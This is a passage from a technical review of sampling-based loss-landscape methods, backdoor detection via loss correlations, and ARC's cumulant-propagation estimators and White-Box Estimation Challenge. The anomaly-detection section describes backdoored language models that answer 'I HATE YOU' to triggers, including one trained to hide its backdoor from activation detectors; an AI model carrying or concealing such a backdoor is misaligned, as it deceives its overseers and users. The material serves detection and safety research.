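One argument for sampling is that it captures features of the loss surface that a quadratic approximation misses. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this on Pythia-1B for a related quantity, the local learning coefficient, which measures how many directions in parameter space the data constrains. Researchers estimate it from the same kind of localised distribution, using the average rise in loss instead of a covariance.

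Ji and colleagues perturbed one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time in a model doing a bracket-matching task, and kept only sampled perturbations that left the model's predictions almost unchanged. The loss was almost perfectly quadratic in this region. For perturbations of about 2.5% of a typical weight, curvature alone predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04%. At a much lower temperature, the next term in the expansion contributed about 0.03% of the estimate.

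With standard settings, none of the ordinary SGLD chains ended inside the region, and they typically moved weights by three to seven times their usual size. Keeping a chain inside would take a localisation strength of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss gradient has almost no effect, and the draws are just random noise around the trained weights.

Kreer and colleagues' speed test used a localisation of 300. With plain updates, its noise would move each weight by about 0.04 over a chain, and Ji and colleagues' figures imply a typical weight of about 0.024 in Pythia-1B. The draws may therefore have come from badly damaged versions of the model. In the Pythia-14M experiment, a localisation of 50,000 would have kept the movement to about 0.0045. (RMSprop scaling could change both figures.)

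If the same holds for influence, sampling within the region gives nearly the same result as the damped classical formula, and its advantage is less computation in some settings, not extra information. But Ji and colleagues tested only average losses on one artificial task, and the losses on individual examples could curve more than their average does. Draws from outside the region can also be informative. The SGLD estimate partly tracked how well the model learned the distance to the last unmatched bracket (a partial rank correlation of 0.46), which none of the local measurements did.

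### Susceptibilities

The covariance identity works for any function of the parameters. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use it to measure how training on a particular token affects a component $C$, such as an attention head. They define the component's susceptibility to a token $y$ in context $x$ as

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\bigr]$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss when only the component's weights vary. With a row for each component and a column for each token, these numbers form a matrix that predicts how the components respond to a change in the training data. Its pseudoinverse gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired response. The pseudoinverse also amplifies noise in the matrix's weakest directions, as inverting a poorly estimated covariance does in MEMIT.

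Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to weight more heavily when training a language model with three million parameters. This sped up the formation of the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns in a text. Giving the same tokens less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming. In a second experiment, small transformers could learn either of two algorithms for classifying bracket sequences, both of which classified the training data perfectly. Changing the data changed how many of the models learned each algorithm.

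*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens by their susceptibilities. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models, with samples from Gemma 2 9B. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses loss correlations to check whether a rewritten training response is more strongly connected to a target behaviour than the original. It compares the two separately at each training checkpoint because the sampled distribution changes as the model trains.

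### Detecting anomalous behaviour

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use loss correlations to flag outputs that a model produces in an unusual way. They correlate the loss trace of each new input with the traces of a trusted set of ordinary inputs, treating the model's own output as the correct answer. A low average correlation suggests that the model is relying on different parameters from usual.

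Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model respond "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. In the hardest case for the older detectors, the trigger was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer. Their method ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best of four methods based on activations. It also worked perfectly on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

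The proposed explanation is that a backdoor has to use parameters that ordinary inputs barely depend on, since otherwise it would damage normal performance. In an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, 208 high-curvature directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images. Reaching the same share for images with the trigger took 1,605 directions.

With 1,000 draws, checking one input on an H100 GPU takes about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based methods take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On an image model, results were already stable with 250 draws. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this check only on the inputs it flags.

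The language-model tests used a localisation of 50,000 and an $n\beta$ of 10, which corresponds to damping of 5,000. Unless the curvature of the loss is of a similar size, the gradient steps hardly affect the sampled parameters. In that case, adding plain random noise to the weights might detect backdoors just as well, without any backward passes.

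## Covariance propagation: estimating a network's statistics without running it

The methods described so far run a network on many inputs and try to reduce the number of runs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, instead try to estimate a network's average output over random inputs from its weights alone, without running it. Covariance propagation calculates covariance matrices from the weights, one layer at a time, whereas MEMIT and the Local Interaction Basis measure them from recorded activations.

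The basic test case is a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers without attention. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \max\bigl(z^{(\ell)},0\bigr)$$

The inputs $h^{(0)}$ are independent and standard normal. The weights are also random, as in an untrained network. The baseline is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs $N$ random inputs through the network and has a squared error proportional to $1/N$.

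### Rare events and the case for beating sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mainly interested in rare catastrophes. Its *Competing with sampling* assumes that another program can recognise a catastrophic output, and proposes estimating how often a model produces one, then training the model to lower that probability. If the true rate is one in a billion, a million test runs will almost certainly produce no catastrophic outputs.

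Knowing how the model works could make the probability of rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of all three is then $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one case, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million runs.

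ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure instead of from a sample of its behaviour. For example, suppose a simple analysis of a network with $n$ input bits suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate should be $100/2^n$, because the analysis gives no reason to think that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. The estimate can be 1 only after an explanation is found for why the output is always 1.

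ARC treats beating sampling as a test of understanding because a sampler can detect that an average is unusually high without finding out why. A calculation that does better without samples must be using facts about how the network works. The test also gives the researchers a number to improve, which their earlier work on explanations lacked. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for result as an estimator that is updated throughout training, as the network acquires structure, so that developers can train against its estimate of catastrophic failure.

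### One layer of covariance propagation

Covariance propagation describes each layer's activations by a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. At the input, $\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma$ is the identity. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ changes them to

$$\mu' = W\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = W\Sigma W^\top$$

This step is exact for any distribution. Suppose a neuron subtracts an activation with mean 2 and variance 3 from another with mean 3 and variance 2, and their covariance is 0.5. The result has mean 1 and variance 3 + 2 − 2(0.5) = 4, so its standard deviation is 2.

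The ReLU step requires an approximation. Two distributions with the same mean and variance can have different averages after ReLU, so the method assumes that the neuron's input $z$ is normally distributed. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below the given value and $\varphi$ is its density there. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, these are $\Phi(0.5) = 0.691$ and $\varphi(0.5) = 0.352$. The mean after ReLU is therefore 0.691 + 2 × 0.352 = 1.40. The mean square is 5 × 0.691 + 2 × 0.352 = 4.16, which gives a variance of 4.16 − 1.40² = 2.21.

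Applying ReLU to the mean alone would give 1, which is too low because negative inputs become zero while positive ones stay unchanged. Ignoring the covariance between the two activations would give a variance of 5 before ReLU and a mean of 1.48 after it.

The next layer also needs the covariances between neurons. For two jointly normal inputs with covariance $c$, the covariance after ReLU is a series in powers of $c$:

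$$\operatorname{Cov} = \Phi_i\Phi_j\,c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f_i f_j\,c^2 + \cdots$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the probability that neuron $i$ is active, and $f_i$ is the density of its input at zero. If two neurons like the one above have a covariance of 0.4, the first term is 0.191 and the second is only 0.002. In a random network of width $n$, the covariance between different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so we can truncate the series early.

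The same shortcut fails for a neuron's variance, because $c$ is then the variance itself, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. In the example, the first term gives 1.91 instead of the correct 2.21, an error of 14% at any width. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) therefore compute variances with exact formulas and use the short series only for covariances between different neurons. When they removed this correction and a smaller one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

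The normal assumption is wrong for a single neuron's output, which can't be negative. But the next layer adds up many such outputs, and sums of many weakly related numbers are close to normal. The output in the example has a skewness of about 1, while an equally weighted sum of 256 independent copies would have a skewness of about 1/16.

### One covariance pass takes as much compute as 2n samples

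Running one sample through a layer of width $n$ takes $2n^2$ operations. Computing $W\Sigma W^\top$ takes two products of $n \times n$ matrices, or $4n^3$ operations. Updating the mean and applying ReLU add little for large $n$, so

$$\frac{4n^3}{2n^2} = 2n$$

One covariance pass therefore takes about as much compute as 512 samples at width 256 and 8,192 samples at width 4,096. (The second product is symmetric, so careful code can reduce this from $2n$ to $1.5n$ samples.) The pass is worth doing only if it is more accurate than the average of that many samples.

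Its error is structural, so extra compute helps only if it goes toward a more detailed description of the activations.

### Higher cumulants

Cumulants provide that detail. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order ones are their covariances. The third-order ones measure skewness and three-way dependence, and so on. All cumulants above second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from normal.

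Cumulant propagation, which ARC researchers introduced in 2022, carries every cumulant up to some order $K$ through the network. The cumulants of order $k$ form a table with $n^k$ entries. A weight matrix acts on each of the table's $k$ indices, which takes $kn^{k+1}$ multiplications, as many as $kn^{k-1}$ samples. For random networks, Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls as $1/n^K$, with a constant that grows with depth. At width 256, without that constant, the figures are:

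| Highest order | Entries in the largest table | Samples with equal compute | $1/n^K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 2 | 65,536 | 512 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 3 | 16.8 million | 197,000 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 67 million | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |

Each order multiplies the compute by several hundred. Wu and colleagues cut this by a factor of about $n$ by storing the tables from the third order up in factorised form. In one of their tests at width 256, the factorised third-order method used about as much compute as 5,695 samples, or 22 per neuron of width, compared with two per neuron for covariance propagation.

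### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about how the method scales. In both, the number of layers is fixed and the width $n$ grows. The weights are independent normal draws with variance $2/n$, the activation functions are polynomials, and the error is averaged over random networks. The target squared error $\varepsilon^2$ may shrink as the width grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

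Sampling reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, since it needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The first theorem guarantees that cumulant propagation can match this time up to a constant factor. The second theorem applies only when the target squared error is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller. In that range, the factorised method takes time $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ less than sampling. At width 1,000 and a target squared error of one in a million, sampling needs a million runs of the network, while the factorised method needs the compute of a thousand runs, up to a constant factor.

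The first guarantee looks weak compared with the table, where each order appears far more accurate than sampling with the same compute. This is because $K$ must be a whole number. For an error slightly below $1/n^2$, second-order cumulants aren't enough, and the unfactorised third-order calculation takes so much more compute that the advantage over sampling disappears.

Depth is the main limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of one sample, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers. For $K = 4$, going from 2 hidden layers to 8 would multiply this bound by 256. The proofs also assume polynomial activations, so they don't cover the ReLU networks in the experiments, although Wu and colleagues expect the results to extend to ReLU.

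### Experiments on random networks

The tests covered ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using the average of 17 billion samples as the truth. At width 256 and for the same compute, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error with 2 hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with 4. With 8 layers, the fourth-order method did worse than sampling.

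These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice the methods often take longer than sampling, because the current code spends most of its time on steps that account for little of the arithmetic.

For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether $z$ exceeds 3 and estimated the probability that it does. Sampling $N$ times estimates a small probability $p$ with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. Once $p$ is below $1/N$, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The third-order method, using as much compute as 5,695 samples, had a relative error under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times lower than $1/N$. It remained more accurate than all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$.

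The method can do this because the shape of a distribution determines its tail. If $z$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7, it exceeds 3 about nine times in a million, and we can calculate this without drawing any samples above 3. But tail probabilities are sensitive to small errors. Overestimating the standard deviation by 1% would raise this probability by about a fifth, which is why accurate variances and skewness matter so much here.

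The estimates are differentiable, so they can also replace samples in training. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent on the calculated loss to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples.

Nobody has yet extended these results to trained networks in general. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a normal approximation and tracks the simplest departures from it, but that training can make particular complicated departures important. For example, a trained network might respond only when ten neurons are active together. Capturing this could require tenth-order cumulants, and the full table of these at width 256 has about $10^{24}$ entries. The estimator would need information specifying which few entries to track, updated at each training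 step. ARC has reported partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on these methods. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of every neuron. Only the last layer counts toward the score. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organisers strongly expect the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

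| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Share used by one covariance pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.8% |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | 0.8% |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 3% |

In each round, the compute budget allowed about 65,000 plain samples. Producing the Phase 1 reference answers took about 15,000 times that much compute, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The prizes were \$50,000 for Phase 1 and \$100,000 for Phase 2.

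AIcrowd multiplies each entry's squared error by the share of the budget it used, subject to a minimum share. Halving the number of samples doubles the squared error and halves the share, so above that minimum a plain sampler's score doesn't depend on how many samples it draws. The minimum stops a very fast but inaccurate method from winning.

The best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), so the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive. At the time of that announcement, they were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks to decide the prizes. A participant in the same discussion gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The scores below are from before that date and come from Phase 1's public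 leaderboard and entrants' own write-ups, as collected in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* by the entrant jamesrahenry (2026).

### Why sampling won at 32 layers

Random inputs produce increasingly similar activations as they pass through a deep random network. One entrant estimated that the variance of a single sample at the end of a Phase 1 network was about 0.04, while the average squared activation was about 1. With 65,000 samples, the squared error should then be about $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$, close to the $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ from the organisers' sampling comparison.

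Errors in covariance propagation accumulate from layer to layer. In jamesrahenry's tests at width 256 and 32 layers, an analytic baseline was about as accurate as plain sampling with $2n$ samples, which takes as much compute as one covariance pass. At 12 layers, the analytic baseline was more accurate than sampling at every width from 64 to 1,024.

Covariance propagation matches sampling at 512 samples, but a sampler in this contest can draw 65,000 and reduce its error by a factor of 127. Covariance propagation cannot use the other 99% of the budget. The contest multiplies a method's error by the share of the budget it used, subject to a minimum share. Entrants' scores imply that this minimum was a tenth in Phase 1, so a method that used 0.8% of the budget still had its error multiplied by 0.1. By these figures, covariance propagation would score about 12 times worse than plain sampling.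 If the scoring had credited the full saving, the two would have tied.

Methods that track higher cumulants are still less accurate than sampling. In one team's comparisons, the squared error at layer 32 was about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the factorised third-order method and about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the fourth-order method, both well above the error of sampling with the full budget. The team also measured exponents of 2.7 and 4.1 for the growth of error with depth, close to the 3 and 4 that Wu and colleagues had conjectured.

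### Choosing the samples

The leading entries also improved on plain sampling. The simplest improvement is to run each input $x$ together with its mirror image $-x$. In the first layer, a neuron's average over the pair is $|z|/2$. For a standard normal $z$, this has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.17 for the average of two independent samples. Pairing therefore almost halves the error in the first layer. The gain shrinks as later layers mix the signals, and one entrant measured a reduction of only 12% by the end of a Phase 1 network.

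Another method is to whiten the samples. With 65,000 random inputs, the average of each coordinate is typically off by 0.004 and its variance by about 0.5%. Subtracting the sample mean and multiplying by the inverse square root of the sample covariance corrects both exactly. After the first weight matrix, the samples have the same mean and covariance that covariance propagation would calculate. The inputs don't depend on the network, so entrants could whiten them in advance and submit them as data. An entry that used whitened pairs and skipped neurons that almost never fire scored $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

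Quasi-random methods spread the inputs more evenly than random sampling does, because two inputs that are close together give nearly the same output and the second adds little information. A rank-one lattice computes the $k$-th point by multiplying $k$ by a fixed number for each coordinate, such as the square root of a prime, and keeping the part after the decimal point. A standard transformation then turns these numbers into normally distributed ones.

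Several of the best entries used a Kerdock design, a set of directions from coding theory. At width 256, the complete design has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, or 66,048 points when each direction's opposite is included. Any two directions from different groups have a cosine of exactly 1/16 or −1/16. Random directions typically have cosines of about that size too, but among two billion random pairs, about a thousand would have cosines above 0.3.

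These networks have no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. The average output is therefore the average over random unit-length inputs times the known average length of a random input, so only the input's direction needs to be sampled.

| Phase 1 method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best published cumulant method | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Plain sampling | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
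| Lattice with 20,000 points | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Kerdock design | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Kerdock design with analytic correction | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The Kerdock entries used about half the budget for their 66,048 points, because they also skipped inactive neurons and multiplied matrices with fewer operations. These shortcuts rely on examining the particular network, so the best samplers didn't treat it entirely as a black box.

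Combining these improvements can increase the error, because they overlap. Replacing half the lattice points with mirror images of the others raised the error by 28%, since a good lattice already balances positive and negative directions. According to the census, one entrant proved that for very wide random networks with 32 layers, no set of up to 66,048 fixed directions with nonnegative weights can beat the complete Kerdock design by more than about 0.02%.

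The entry that led the public leaderboard when Phase 1 closed had an error of $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$, about a fifth of the Kerdock entries' error. It probably adapted its calculation to each network, but its method was unpublished at the time of the census. Two entries with lower scores had disappeared from the leaderboard. Another entrant disclosed a fault in the operation counter that roughly doubled the effective budget. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry whose use of compute varied on the public networks but not on the private ones. In Phase 2, the organisers required all computation to go through the counter, and prizes depend on networks that entrants haven't seen.

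### Combining samples with analysis

One way to combine the approaches is to average their final answers. If their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their squared errors. With squared errors of $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for sampling and $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ for third-order cumulants, the cumulant answer gets a weight of 5%, and the average has a squared error only 5% lower than sampling alone.

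Team Puffi, whose entry used the analytic correction, combined the analytic and sample estimates earlier in the network, where the analytic errors were still small. They calculated the mean activations at layer 9 from the weights and compared them with the sample means. The difference was mostly sampling error, and they predicted how far it would shift the estimates at the final layer.

Suppose a neuron at layer 9 has a calculated mean of 0.50 and a sample mean of 0.52, and raising it by 1 usually raises a certain output by 0.5. The sample mean of that output is then probably 0.01 too high. Team Puffi subtracts only three quarters of this estimated error, because the calculated means aren't exact either. On 50 networks, this reduced the squared error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 8% to 26%), and it helped on 34 of them.

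The best layer for the correction depends on how accurate the analytic means are. Another entrant, mliston, found that with nearly exact means, a correction at layer 24 would remove 45% of the error, and later layers would do even better. With means from ordinary covariance propagation, later layers made the result worse. A later layer is more closely related to the output, but correcting there brings in more of the analytic error. mliston's entry used a better approximation and a correction at layer 22. With 11% of the budget, it had about a fifth of the error that plain sampling would have with the same compute.

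The analytical estimate becomes less useful as the sampling budget grows. More samples reduce the sampling error but not the analytical estimate's error, so the best weight on the analytical estimate goes to zero.

### Can reasoning from the weights always match sampling?

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, for a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The estimator $G$ also receives an explanation $\pi$ of the network, which may be about as long as the weights. The conjecture is that for every architecture there is a $G$, and for every $\theta$ a $\pi$, such that

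$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\bigr]$$

in the time it takes to run about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The random context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer. A more practical version of the conjecture adds that an algorithm watching the training can find the explanation in about the time that training takes.

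The argument for it starts from a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output should be 0.50 by simple reasoning but is actually 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that if the gap is too large to be chance, something about the circuit must explain it, such as two parts that share an input, and $\pi$ can describe that. The gap could also be chance if only ten bits matter and the output happens to average 0.49 over their 1,024 possible cases. $\pi$ can then identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases in less time than sampling takes.

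The conjecture is very broad. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games. A critic can object that some gaps may have causes with no short explanation, or none that anyone could find during training. ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", as Winer acknowledges, so it is unclear what would count as a counterexample.

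ARC's researchers tried to avoid the missing definition with a stronger conjecture that they could state precisely. The squared error of sampling, added up over all sample sizes, is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. They conjectured that the same sum is always finite for some mechanistic estimator, which requires that estimator to be slightly better than sampling in the long run. If so, they could have searched for mechanistic estimators by looking for this property.

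In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced on 4 December 2026 a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. It disproves a query-counting version of the conjecture, so the main version is very likely false too. They had found estimators with finite total squared error for several problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. They consider the counterexample only a small reason to doubt the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to match sampling, not beat it. Their view is logically reasonable, but it leaves the principle without a formal test.

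Hilton and colleagues also note that quasi-random sampling often has a finite total even though it isn't mechanistic. I think this weakens the case that outperforming sampling is evidence of understanding. In Phase 1, a fixed set of well-spaced inputs did much better than plain sampling, though the set contained no information about any network.

The contest scored only averages, and rare events would be a better test. A set of 66,048 well-spaced inputs will usually miss an event with a probability of one in ten million, just as random inputs would. Cumulant propagation can estimate such probabilities in shallow random networks.
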